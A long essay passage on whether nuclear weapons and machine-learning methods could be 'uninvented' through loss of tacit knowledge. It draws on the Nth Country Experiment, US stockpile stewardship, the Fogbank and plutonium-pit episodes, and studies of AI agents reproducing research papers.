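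A successful test took years of hard work, including exhaustive trials of the non-nuclear parts. Los Alamos alone used more than 20,000 explosive castings in 18 months of trials. But the record shows that people can acquire the skill without learning it from somebody who has it. The Soviet, French and Chinese teams had little or no personal contact with successful designers and still succeeded within a decade. None of the laboratories in Collins's study of the TEA laser managed this from written sources, though they had nothing like a state's resources. A lost skill could therefore return in years rather than generations if a government wanted it badly enough.

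The hydrogen bomb spread faster still. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union four, Britain five, China three and France eight. The people MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed were also more confident of their calculations for the part of the weapon in which hydrogen fuses, which fits the idea that this step takes less tacit knowledge. But there are other explanations for the speed. Early American work had stalled partly because nobody knew whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, whereas later countries knew it was. They also had laboratories full of people who had just built an atomic bomb.

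### Three physicists and a library

The best evidence against the thesis comes from an experiment that Livermore ran. By the early 1960s American officials were worrying about the "Nth country", their name for whichever state would be next to get the bomb. In 1964 the laboratory set out to discover whether a few good physicists who knew nothing about weapons could design a bomb from published sources. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) describes the results, but most of the technical content remains secret.

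The first two participants were David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished doctorates in physics and worked on the project half-time. Robert Selden, a physicist doing his military service, joined them full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden could not remember having heard of implosion.

They could use any unclassified publication and ask for computing and technical help. When they needed an experiment, they described it in writing, and weapons specialists at Livermore wrote back with what the result would be. All discussion of the design was in writing, because the organisers feared that a raised eyebrow would reveal something. So the three got no help from casual conversation with people who knew the answers. Frank thought this also put them at a disadvantage, since they could not explain and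 defend their ideas to other talented people as designers normally do.

They chose the implosion bomb, the more difficult of the two wartime designs, partly because they found it more interesting. They admitted that they could have finished the simpler one much sooner. After about two and a half years and three person-years of work, they submitted a design they considered credible without a test. In April 1967, Livermore conducted a "hypothetical test", working out on paper what the device would have done.

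It is still unclear how well the design would have worked. Censors removed the report's main conclusions. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design wrote that their own calculations disagreed with the team's, and that confidence in the expected yield was "unwarranted". But the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified records, found that Frank told officials in briefings afterwards that the experiment was a success. The State Department called the design "workable" in a notice. Decades later, Dobson recalled Frank telling the team that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

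Journalists have tended to take this as proof. Stober (2003), in *No Experience Necessary*, reported that three people with no nuclear knowledge could design a working bomb, and Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concluded that lack of access to fissile material, rather than lack of know-how, held countries back. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) disagreed in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, pointing out that nothing in the declassified report showed anyone except the three designers expecting the bomb to work as planned. He suspected a yield of a few kilotons at most, though he called this a hunch. Records released since then make it more likely that Livermore was impressed, but they don't include the calculations, and "success" might only mean that the team had produced something the laboratory had to take seriously.

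If the design was good, it would be strong evidence that published knowledge was enough, by the mid-1960s, for able physicists to design a first-generation weapon on paper. MacKenzie and Spinardi knew of similar reports about undergraduates and about scientists waiting for security clearance, and they treated the general design of an atomic bomb as public knowledge. Their argument depended on the claim that nobody could turn that knowledge into a weapon without further skills. The experiment could not test this claim because, to exclude manufacturing problems, its rules required participants to assume that "any material may be fabricated in any shape".

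The rules excluded much of the work done in the British and Soviet laboratories. Nobody in the experiment had to purify plutonium, shape a part or find out why a part had cracked. People who had spent years doing real experiments supplied the results of the hypothetical ones, so the team benefited indirectly from their experience. A separate estimate in the report allowed for a plutonium plant with several hundred employees.

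When somebody at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because the participants were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. He also said that most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to transfer than a set of stolen blueprints. The National Security Archive notes that MacKenzie and Spinardi made a similar argument almost thirty years later.

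The experiment therefore weakens the first premise but does not refute it. For a simple weapon, the tacit knowledge that matters is probably more about making the weapon than designing it. The people who have this knowledge include machinists, chemists and engineers as well as physicists, and many of them could have learned their trade outside a weapons programme.

### Skill slows a programme down

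Later researchers have mostly asked how to stop weapons spreading, rather than how countries might forget how to make them. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a determined state, but will make its programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. He calls this lack a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. His conclusion seems about right for the cases above and is close to MacKenzie and Spinardi's comparison with friction.

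If skill is scarce, governments can try to stop people acquiring it. American programmes in the 1990s paid former Soviet weapons scientists to stay in civilian work, for fear they would sell their expertise. Carrigan found that the feared exodus never happened, and that successful nuclear states had almost never relied on recruiting foreigners. They sent their own scientists abroad, usually to train in nuclear power, and brought them home. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. This suggests that MacKenzie and Spinardi's table understates how much skill passed between people. The table covers contact with earlier weapons designers, so it would not count a scientist who had learned to handle plutonium in a civilian laboratory abroad.

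Her rule has exceptions. Dennis cites a 2011 report by international inspectors that Iran had apparently brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to help with specialised electronics. In *Constraining potential bomb builders*, a reply to Carrigan, the physicist Ahmad Shariati (2008) doubted that controls on knowledge could work at all. He pointed out that Carrigan had made the lesson of Iran's centrifuge assemblers and their missing gloves explicit knowledge by publishing the story. He also argued that people can produce knowledge as well as import it, so a sufficiently motivated country would probably succeed.

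Despite outside help, Iran, North Korea and Libya had not been able to cut their development times significantly, according to *Ringing in Proliferation* (Montgomery, 2005). Montgomery thought that recent nuclear aspirants lacked tacit knowledge, and recommended putting pressure on the countries that supplied them, such as Pakistan. Libya bought everything in the catalogue of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who ran a smuggling network. After Libya gave up its programme in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates.

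Bomb programmes have become slower. Hymans counted seven countries that began a dedicated weapons project before 1970, and all of them succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had a bomb by 2012, and they took about 17 years. Published information and commercial equipment had improved enormously by then, so if a lack of either had been the main obstacle, the later programmes should have been faster.

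A shortage of tacit knowledge could explain the slowdown, but so could other causes. Hymans blames authoritarian managers, who were more common in the later programmes. He rejects export controls and inspections as the main cause because they became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, at least twenty years after the slowdown began. These causes are hard to separate because the average is based on only three successes.

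The nuclear policy scholar R. Scott Kemp reached a much less reassuring conclusion about one part of the work, uranium enrichment. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argued that better tools and wider access to information should eventually put the technology within reach of developing countries, and may already have done so. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed their technical directors, according to MIT News. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reported his finding that people in 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources".

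Kemp's explanation is that centrifuges have changed little since the 1960s while the general abilities of states have grown. This weakens the case that a long hiatus would make rearmament slow. A country could lose every centrifuge specialist and still have engineers, machine shops and laboratories far better than those that built the first centrifuges. The bomb programmes show that its engineers would have a good deal to relearn, but they would start from a better position than Los Alamos did in 1943.

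## What happened to weapons skill after nuclear testing stopped

The United States has stopped testing nuclear weapons twice, first for almost three years from the end of October 1958 and again since September 1992. Both times the laboratories stayed open and the warheads stayed in service, so neither stop was a hiatus in MacKenzie and Spinardi's sense. But designers lost the main way they had learned their job. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the skill might be gone after two generations, and the second stop has lasted more than thirty years, over half that time.

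The earlier moratorium left designers overconfident about how their warheads were ageing. It ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. George Miller, a former director of Livermore, writes in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025) that the laboratories still explored tiny "hydronuclear" tests during the moratorium, which released less energy than half a pound of explosive.

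In the 1980s, opponents of a test ban used this episode to argue that designers' judgment might fade within three to five years. Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer, disagreed in *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (1987). He reviewed the problems with 14 weapon designs that opponents of a ban cited most often, and concluded that they had little bearing on the warheads then in service. He thought the country could rely on newly made copies of those warheads without testing them. That same year, Miller co-wrote a report to Congress arguing that tests were needed. Miller now accepts that many of the problems date from the early development of the modern arsenal and are very unlikely to recur.

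### How testing ended

In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who began fieldwork at Livermore in 1987, explains how the second moratorium on nuclear testing came about. Senator Mark Hatfield attached it to a bill that also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas, a state President George H. W. Bush needed to win in the 1992 election. Bush signed the bill reluctantly. The last American test, Divider, took place on 23 September 1992.

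The law still allowed up to fifteen more tests to prepare the arsenal for a permanent ban. In May 1993 Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's energy secretary, called the laboratory directors to Washington to explain why they needed the tests. They brought a full-size model of a weapon cut in half. O'Leary had also invited three physicists who favoured a ban, including Kidder, and had the two sides argue in front of her. According to ten people Gusterson interviewed, the meeting went badly for the directors. On the second afternoon one director offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories kept the same resources.

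The government accepted this bargain, but the laboratories were already losing people. Los Alamos shrank from about 15,600 employees to fewer than 12,500 between 1993 and 1995. Between 1993 and 1996 it hired about 115 scientists and engineers while more than 400 left, according to an official commission that the anthropologist Laura McNamara cites in *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006).

### Inspection and calculation instead of explosions

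During the Cold War, American weapons designers learned by making and testing new weapons. A team designed an experimental device, built it, lowered it into a hole in Nevada and exploded it. Towards the end of the Cold War, this cycle took between six months and five years, and several cycles always overlapped (McNamara, 2002, *Representing Time*). The designers then adjusted their computer models to match the result. Webster (2012), in a presentation for Los Alamos, explained that the adjusted models could predict how similar weapons would behave, but that designers needed more tests for a different type of weapon or different conditions. The United States carried out 1,030 tests of its own and 24 with Britain. Ageing warheads were less of a worry than they are now, because the military replaced them often enough to keep their average age below 15 years.

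Stockpile stewardship, the programme that replaced testing in the mid-1990s, maintains the old warheads and studies how they change. Technicians take some of them apart and inspect the pieces. If a material has deteriorated, scientists measure its properties and run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. They can X-ray an implosion, or use the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore, to study materials at the temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion. They put the results into computer simulations, which they check against records of past tests. The plants then replace the warhead's old parts with new ones.

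Since about 2000, the laboratories have judged whether a changed warhead is good enough by comparing margins with uncertainties. If one stage of a weapon needs a certain amount of energy to work, the margin is the amount by which designers expect to exceed that minimum, and the uncertainty is how far wrong they think their figures could be. They can be confident in the weapon if the margin is much larger than the uncertainty, but they need to learn more or change something if the two are close.

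Every year, the directors of the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts) and the commander of the country's nuclear forces give the president separate assessments, in which each must say whether a nuclear test is necessary. Other teams, including one from the rival design laboratory, first look for faults in the evidence.

The laboratories lost less than people might assume when they replaced tests with this system. Miller points out that they never tested any weapon often enough for the results to mean much statistically, and rarely tested under the conditions in which the military intended to use it. The explosions also revealed little about what had happened inside the device. In the last decade of testing, the laboratories exploded one type of weapon from the arsenal each year to check that it worked, but a 2002 report by the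 National Academies found that all but two of these tests used newly made warheads. If the tests had continued in the same way, designers would have learned little from them about ageing, which is their main problem today.

The laboratories have also learned things they did not know when they could test. For decades, some nuclear explosions appeared to break the law of conservation of energy in their calculations. Livermore scientists noticed the discrepancy in the 1960s, but designers lived with it because they could always do another test. Stewardship scientists solved it with better theory, simulation and experiments. They have also used measured physics to replace some of the numbers that designers once adjusted by judgment.

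This is codification on a large scale, and it is a serious problem for the idea that a test ban would slowly destroy knowledge of nuclear weapons. The ban gave the laboratories a reason, and several billion dollars a year, to write down what they had previously managed by trial and error. They have not finished. The National Academies found that the design programs still contained parts fitted to observations rather than derived from basic physics, and Miller says that no single simulation method can yet reproduce the whole record of past tests. Miller's account deserves some caution, since he helped create stewardship and most of its successes are secret.

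### Learning to design without seeing a test

Gusterson argues that nuclear tests were a way to judge people as well as weapons. Apprentices learned from them, and colleagues found out whose judgment to trust. A senior designer at Los Alamos complained to McNamara that lawyers have the bar exam and doctors have medical boards, but his profession had relied on nuclear tests to certify its experts. He did not know who would certify their replacements.

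The obvious danger was that new designers would believe whatever results their computers produced. In 1995 another senior designer told Gusterson that an inexperienced designer with a computer program is like a drunk driver who wrongly believes their judgment is excellent. Miller thinks overconfidence is still the main risk at the laboratories. He doubts that a few demonstration tests would reduce it, because they would probably succeed and make people more confident. He thinks designers would have to attempt difficult new designs and be allowed to fail.

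Other experiments can partly replace nuclear tests. The National Ignition Facility's former director had predicted that by late 2012 the facility would get more energy out of its fuel than the laser put in. It did not, and a government report that year criticized the facility because its experiments had produced less energy than computer programs predicted. The facility succeeded only in December 2022. Designers therefore faced a wrong prediction and spent ten years trying to put it right, which is close to the experience nuclear tests used to give them. But the fuel capsule is not a warhead, so success with the laser does not directly show that someone can judge the effect of a nick or a crack in an old weapon.

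Laboratories also began teaching in classrooms what people had once picked up at work. In the late 1990s, designers at Los Alamos set up a two-year secret course called TITANS for recent PhD graduates. Each student had to write a thesis and defend it before senior weapon designers. Each year, Sandia took about a dozen junior engineers out of their normal jobs to learn how the whole weapons programme fitted together.

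McNamara, who spent six years at Los Alamos from 1997, sat in on TITANS classes. The lecturers mixed physics with stories about designers who had rescued a hopeless idea or failed embarrassingly. She thought the stories taught newcomers how the community thinks and persuaded them to join it. One student, a young physicist who worked closely with two of the laboratory's most respected designers, told her there was "a lore to doing things" and that he was learning it.

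Old and new practitioners were working side by side, which is how tacit knowledge is supposed to survive. A young physicist could learn how his older colleagues thought about a weapon, but without nuclear tests he could not see their predictions fail. McNamara found most of the designers she met enthusiastic. Some of Gusterson's interviewees at Livermore were less impressed, and one compared looking after old warheads to "polishing turds".

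The specialists who had measured the explosions fared worse than the designers. They had been among the most powerful groups at Los Alamos, but the laboratory recruited few successors after 1992. By 2000, the average age of technical staff in their division was 49, and one group had lost most of its members to retirement in four years. McNamara watched a retiree annotate the data from a 1980s test. "This is all in my head," he said. He was annotating the data because many things could distort the measurements, and a reader without test experience might not know to allow for them.

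Gusterson was struck by how fast Livermore went from insisting that it could not guarantee its weapons without nuclear tests to insisting that it could, a change that happened within a decade. The laboratories may have learned to do without tests, adapted their beliefs to keep their funding, or both. Outsiders would find it hard to tell, since the only direct way to check the designers' confidence would be to explode a weapon.

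### Coordination as a skill

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, argued in 2007 that MacKenzie and Spinardi's thesis was too simple about who holds weapons knowledge, which is spread over many specialties, with designers having only part of it. McNamara's description of a nuclear test supports his argument. A test needed chemists, machinists, drillers, geologists, electricians and crane operators as well as physicists, and she was confident that nobody had ever understood all of it.

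Sims called the skill of coordinating these groups "transactional knowledge". It is easy to overlook because a project can go wrong even when every specialist is excellent. A metallurgist may know how a new alloy behaves, for instance, but not which other teams need that information before they finish their own work.

After the laboratories stopped developing new weapons, their staff fell out of practice at working together on a complete design. They relearned this skill in the 2000s through the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a project to replace Cold War designs with one that had much larger margins against failure and would not need a nuclear test. Congress later stopped the project, so it never produced a weapon.

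Sims also found that stewardship had created new skills. People who inspect old warheads learn how the weapons deteriorate, which their predecessors had less need to know when the military replaced warheads every 15 or 20 years. He concluded that knowledge of nuclear weapons changes more than it disappears.

Sims's criticism weakens the idea that a test ban alone could uninvent the bomb by accident. It doesn't undermine the main argument, because he expected that closing the laboratories and the production complex would uninvent nuclear weapons within a generation or two. He disagrees with MacKenzie and Spinardi about what preserves the skill. He thinks it depends on institutions that give specialists a reason to work together, and that tests were only one such reason.

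The replacement warhead is also evidence that a lost skill can be recovered, but it may make recovery look too easy. The laboratories relearned coordination after about fifteen years, when many people who had developed weapons in the 1980s were still alive and often still employed. After a gap of sixty years, the laboratories would have no experienced developers left to consult.

McNamara reached a similar conclusion from her fieldwork. She thought the weapons community had survived because the government still wanted a nuclear deterrent and newcomers still believed in the work. In a later paper, *Repairing Credibility* (2012), Sims and the sociologist Christopher Henke described the move to stewardship as a repair job in which the laboratories had to rearrange their people, machines and procedures so that others would keep believing their assurances about the weapons. A laboratory could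 keep either its credibility or its weapons skill without the other.

### The material nobody could make

Skill disappeared more clearly in the factories, where some kinds of work stopped. The best-known example is Fogbank, the code name for a secret material that the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made for the W76, a warhead carried on submarine missiles. Production ended in 1989. About ten years later, the government decided to refurbish the W76 and found that it needed more Fogbank.

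According to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, Y-12 had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. The plant built a new facility and struggled to make the material there, while the government spent $23 million on a possible substitute. Solving the production problems cost $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warhead by at least a year, to 2008.

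Los Alamos published an explanation in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* the same year. Fogbank depended on an impurity in one of its original ingredients, though the people who made it in the 1980s had not known this. Modern suppliers purified the ingredient better, and the finished material came out wrong.

This is what Collins calls unrecognized knowledge, and it is some of the best evidence for the thesis. Neither better records of the intended process nor a retired worker would have revealed the impurity. Engineers at the plant had to do research, as MacKenzie and Spinardi said people would after a skill had died. But they still had specimens of the old material, a nearby laboratory and plenty of money, and they succeeded. Once they had identified the impurity, they could write it down in a sentence. Recovering the skill took years and cost tens of millions of dollars, in a programme that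 spent billions every year.

### Making plutonium cores again

The United States used to make pits, the plutonium cores of a warhead's first stage, at Rocky Flats, near Denver. Scheber (2025) recounts that the plant closed abruptly in 1989 because it was breaking regulations, in the middle of a production run for the W88 submarine warhead. In 1991 President Bush announced that it would not reopen, which left the military with about a third of the W88s it had planned. Joseph Martz of Los Alamos wrote in *Without Testing* (2014) that the country had ended its ability to produce new weapons "with very little forethought". In the ten years after production ended, the country permanently shut more than half of its weapons complex.

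Los Alamos took over the work on a small scale. In 2007, eighteen years after Rocky Flats closed, it completed its first pit suitable for the arsenal. It had made about thirty by 2011, when production stopped again. In October 2024 it finished the first pit for a new warhead, the W87-1. Congress has required the capacity to make at least 80 pits a year by 2030, but the government expects to miss that date. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office identified at least $18 billion to $24 billion in potential costs for reaching that capacity. Kim Budil, the director of Livermore, wrote in *From Stewardship to Transformation* (2025), edited by Brad Roberts, that pit production had restarted but still had to grow significantly.

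Forgotten skill explains part of these delays and their cost, but most of the money is for buildings and equipment that can handle plutonium safely under modern rules. Los Alamos had worked with plutonium continuously since the 1940s, so its staff were never starting from nothing. Politics also contributed, because for much of the 1990s and 2000s nobody in Washington was in a hurry for new pits. The example shows that a country can keep its designers, its test data and thousands of finished warheads and still need decades to restore an industrial capacity. It is weaker evidence of how fast tacit knowledge fades.

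Miller also considers the production plants a bigger problem than the absence of tests. In 1974 he took charge of a group at Livermore whose design had failed in a test. The group produced a completely new design, and the weapons complex built and successfully tested it in about four months. He credits urgency, a willingness to take risks and a large, capable set of factories, as well as good design tools, and thinks the complex has gradually lost most of this. If he is right, some of what looks like lost skill is poor organisation, which is much the same difficulty that Hymans raised about Iraq.

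### Designers and warheads in 2025 and 2026

In 2005 Linton Brooks, who ran the government's nuclear weapons agency, called weapons designers an endangered species, according to Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*. There must now be very few designers with substantial test experience. If full training took about ten years, as estimated, someone who finished a doctorate at 27 and was fully trained by the last test would be at least 71 in 2026. Younger staff could have worked on a test or two as beginners, but even they are near the end of their careers, so the gap in experience that MacKenzie and Spinardi expected has almost arrived.

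The annual assessments still conclude that the warheads are reliable and that the country does not need to test. As far as anyone outside can tell, the skills that stewardship uses are in good condition. There is more doubt about the skills it does not use. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a think tank, argued that extending the life of old warheads exercises only a few design skills at a time and that others have atrophied. It wanted the laboratories to build prototypes and rely less on simulation. Miller, who disagrees with those calling for new tests, also thinks that the skills needed for major changes to a warhead have atrophied. Their agreement is better evidence than either view alone, though both have been arguing for investment in nuclear weapons.

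The laboratories are beginning to practise some of these skills again. They are developing the W87-1 warhead for a new land-based missile called Sentinel. Delays to the missile have held up flight tests, so engineers are using simulations and ground experiments to keep the warhead on schedule. Budil says the laboratories are also exploring two new concepts as candidates for a fast prototyping effort. Miller expects the next designs to differ in some details from anything the country has tested, but to stay within the range that past tests covered. More than thirty years after testing stopped, designers are still cautiously extending what was learned from a thousand tests, which a country without that record could not do.

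Explosive testing is a political issue again. In September 2025 Mark Schneider, writing for the same think tank, compared stewardship to putting new aircraft into service without ever flying them. At the end of October, President Trump said he had ordered the military to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and claimed that Russia and China were testing theirs. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings* (2025) quotes a State Department finding that Russia had carried out small nuclear tests since 1996 despite its moratorium. The department expressed only "concerns" about activity at China's test site.

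In November, while the American moratorium was still in force, Miller published his reply. In 1992 he had told Congress that the country was not ready for much tighter limits on testing, partly because nobody had found a way to stop expertise and judgment from eroding. He now believes that stewardship provides a way to do so. He also expects a new testing programme to cost substantially more than the old one, which cost $548 million in 1985 (about $1.65 billion in today's money), and to come at the expense of the experiments that keep designers in practice.

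Testing is itself a skill that has gone largely unused. In the late 1990s, people at Los Alamos were already asking whether they could test if a president ordered it, and some of the equipment was becoming obsolete. The laboratories have kept some of the skill by continuing underground experiments with plutonium in Nevada that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) estimated only that preparing a test would take more than six months.

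### Recording what the experts know

The laboratories began trying to save their experts' knowledge almost as soon as testing stopped. Livermore started a project in 1993 to capture knowledge at risk of disappearing, and it soon grew to include other American sites and Britain's weapons laboratory. Sandia filmed groups of veterans discussing their past projects, then transcribed and indexed the recordings. At Los Alamos, one expert wanted to document the last tests, including who had been responsible for what, in enough detail to help anyone who had to organise another.

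These projects had determined advocates, but support for them was uneven. In the late 1990s a congressional commission criticised the Department of Energy for having no comprehensive plan. Managers cared more about current weapons than about what their successors might forget. Secrecy was another obstacle, because a complete electronic archive of weapons knowledge would be a prime target for spies. Some critics also saw the preservation of design skill as a way around the test ban. In 1998 Sandia cancelled a bomb-guidance project that it had defended as practice for its engineers, after opponents accused the lab of evading limits on weapons design.

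McNamara doubted that archives could do what their advocates hoped, even with full support. People write a memo or a drawing in the middle of a job, for colleagues who already know what the job is. Once the job is over and those colleagues have gone, a later reader can see what the document contains without knowing how to use it. She thought it was more important to give new people real problems to solve with the old records. Stewardship has done this with the test data, which designers constantly use to check their simulations.

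In 2025 Budil still described the retirement of the people who designed and built the arsenal as a significant challenge. Her chapter recommends mentoring, recorded interviews and case studies to capture their judgment, experience and intuition. She also wants engineers to record the reasons for each design decision alongside the specifications, although much of the work is still on paper. Artificial intelligence could search the archives, find precedents for a problem and act as a "digital expert" for new staff. Early efforts to use the archives this way have begun.

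Such a system could make a large archive far more useful, especially to someone who does not know what to look for, but it would still depend on what people had recorded. A digital expert trained on Y-12's files in 2000 could have found every surviving note about Fogbank, but the people who wrote those notes did not know about the impurity.

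## How much of machine learning is written down

Researchers train a model by running a program, which has to specify every step exactly enough for a computer to carry it out. A laboratory that keeps the program, data and settings of a training run therefore has instructions that other people with suitable chips can follow, even if they don't understand them. The specifications for a warhead part, by contrast, always left something to the maker's judgment.

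This is a serious problem for premise 1 of the uninvention argument, that explicit knowledge is not enough, but only when the goal is to repeat a run that somebody has already got working. Anyone who wants to train a better model needs to know why the engineers chose those settings, what else they tried, and how they would have noticed a problem, and the files may not record any of this. The companies that train frontier models also mostly keep these files private.

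### What anyone can read

Outside those companies, machine learning researchers publish a great deal. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) examined 687 papers from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. About three quarters came with both code and data, and a third came with trained weights as well.

Some developers release whole models along with the materials used to make them. Hugging Face, which hosts and develops open models, has published the training datasets for some of its small language models and what it calls an engineering blueprint for one of them. Its *SmolLM3* also reports a method that did not work. Giving the model extra books, code and long web pages to help it handle long documents did not improve its scores. The articles on the TEA laser seldom included this kind of information, which people had to get by visiting or telephoning someone.

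Hugging Face has also published long manuals. One, described in The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how to train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*, is free, runs to nearly 100 pages and draws on more than 4,000 experiments in spreading training over as many as 512 chips. A later one, *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), covers what published research leaves out. It criticizes research reports because they "only show what worked" and omit the debugging at two in the morning, the sudden jumps in a model's error, and a subtle bug in the code that divides a model among chips. Tunstall's abstract for the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* adds that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper.

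These engineers agree with MacKenzie and Spinardi that the literature is incomplete, but they then wrote down much of what was missing. Much of the missing knowledge was therefore what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people can describe if they make the effort. Hugging Face had a commercial reason to make the effort, since its business depends on other people training and sharing models, whereas bomb designers had strong reasons not to publish.

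### What the companies keep to themselves

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that many of his industry's algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Mezha's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies*. He was asking the American government for help against Chinese spies, so he had a motive to stress how easily somebody could steal them. If he is right, though, these secrets are fully written down. Keeping them from competitors may slow the spread of AI, but they would survive a pause in the work unless somebody deleted the files.

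Companies can also lose control of such files in a moment. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally leaked about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. The leaked code did not reveal how Anthropic trains its models, but training code is also text and could leak in the same way.

Engineers' judgment is harder to steal or store, because their code contains the improvements they have made but not their ability to find new ones. In the interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that building a big model depends on many improvements of a few percent each, such as making the basic calculations run faster on the chips and stopping rounding errors from spoiling the result. He called this "a deep engineering practice", without which a company cannot use as many chips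 as it now does.

Chen and a colleague also review about 300 research projects every month or two and decide which should get computing time. OpenAI uses more computing power on exploratory work like this than on training the models it releases. The results can go into a database, but it is less clear that anyone could write down how to tell which projects are promising. That skill resembles the judgment that weapons designers took ten years to acquire.

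Companies pay as if the knowledge were in people. Chen said that Meta had tried to recruit half of his direct reports, and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had delivered homemade soup to some OpenAI researchers. This is limited evidence of tacit knowledge, because recruits bring secrets as well as skill, and a company might pay a fortune for someone who can remember a few lines of code.

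### Reproducing a result from the paper

Collins found nobody who had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone. The equivalent test in machine learning is whether people can reproduce a paper's results without its code. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an effort by Edward Raff, a machine learning researcher, that succeeded with 162 of 255 papers, or nearly two thirds. But most research papers describe something far smaller than a frontier model, and Raff was already an expert with the skills that the papers' authors took for granted. People starting again after sixty years might not have those skills.

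More recent tests have used AI agents, models that can write and run programs on their own. Agents are useful subjects because they have never worked beside the people whose results they are trying to reproduce. They learned mostly from text and code, and from practice on tasks. If an agent succeeds, explicit knowledge and some trial and error must have been enough, but a failure could mean either that the paper was incomplete or that the agent was incompetent.

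*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could replicate 20 prominent machine learning papers from scratch. It divided the work into 8,316 small requirements so that agents could earn partial credit, and the best agent scored 21.0 percent. On three of the papers, people with machine learning PhDs scored 41.4 percent after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6 percent. A leading conference had singled out all 20 papers, but they did not contain everything needed to replicate them, so the organisers had to write a supplement to each one with clarifications from its authors.

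By the spring of 2026 the scores were higher but still well short of full reproduction. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reported 33.7 percent for an agent system called AiScientist and 29.5 percent for OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. The grading model was different, so the comparison with 2025 is only approximate, and there are stronger models now.

Agents find it much easier to rerun code that already works. Princeton HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* tests this, and its organisers have declared it solved, but they had chosen only papers whose code worked. Salunkhe and colleagues did not screen papers for working code, so they could compare results according to what each paper's authors had released. They gave four agents 100 papers, each with a particular result to reproduce and a limit on computing time.

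| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Share of the 687 papers | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | Run the code | 33% | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 44% | 27% |
| No code, but the data is public | Write the code from the paper | 13% | 15% |

The agents did worst without code, as we would expect if premise 1 is true. But missing knowledge can't explain why the best agent failed on more than half of the papers for which it had everything. None of the four agents used one of the strongest models of late 2026, and they tended to give up early, using on average only 29 percent of their computing allowance in failed attempts. Their low scores partly reflect these limitations, so they don't measure how much of machine learning is tacit.

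### Recovering what the authors left out

In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the missing knowledge directly. They built an agent system, PaperRepro, with a separate method for each of Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge (relational, somatic and collective).

For relational knowledge, PaperRepro looks at the papers the target paper cites and their code. Authors often leave out a step because they took it from earlier work and expect readers to know it. The system works out which pieces it can reuse, which it must adapt and which it must write itself. In recommendation systems and time-series analysis, more than 70 percent of the resulting code came from earlier papers.

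For somatic knowledge, PaperRepro runs the program, reads error messages and results, and makes repairs until the result is close enough or it runs out of attempts. For collective knowledge, it practises on groups of related papers and records recurring habits that improve its results. The first were simple engineering rules, and later ones included training tricks and eventually general advice about method.

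The researchers tested PaperRepro on 40 recent papers in three fields. They measured the percentage gap in performance between the agent's program and the paper's original program. The average gap was 10.0 percent, against about 35 percent for the best earlier system. In tests on two of the fields, turning off the trial runs increased the gap from about 10 percent to about 50 percent. Turning off either of the other two methods increased it less. Some of the increase without trial runs must come from programs that did not run at all, since their performance was counted as zero.

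The result is impressive, but Li and colleagues use "tacit" in an unusual sense. They call a decision tacit if the agent cannot make it from the paper alone but can with the help of related code, trial runs and lessons from similar papers. By this definition, all tacit knowledge is recoverable. Collins also meant something else by somatic knowledge, which belongs to the body. A program that fails to run is more like a badly wired laser. A helpful author could have put most of what PaperRepro recovered, including standard ways of preparing data, in an appendix.

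The notes on collective habits are a clear case of codification, because a newcomer could use them without joining the community they came from. Li and colleagues gave the notes written by one model to other models, whose results improved by about 9 to 13 percent on average. All of this concerned small models in established fields, with hundreds of published examples to learn from, but there are far fewer published examples of frontier training runs.

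### How outsiders rebuilt reasoning models

The history of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, provides better evidence about frontier methods. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a comparable model, R1, the following January.

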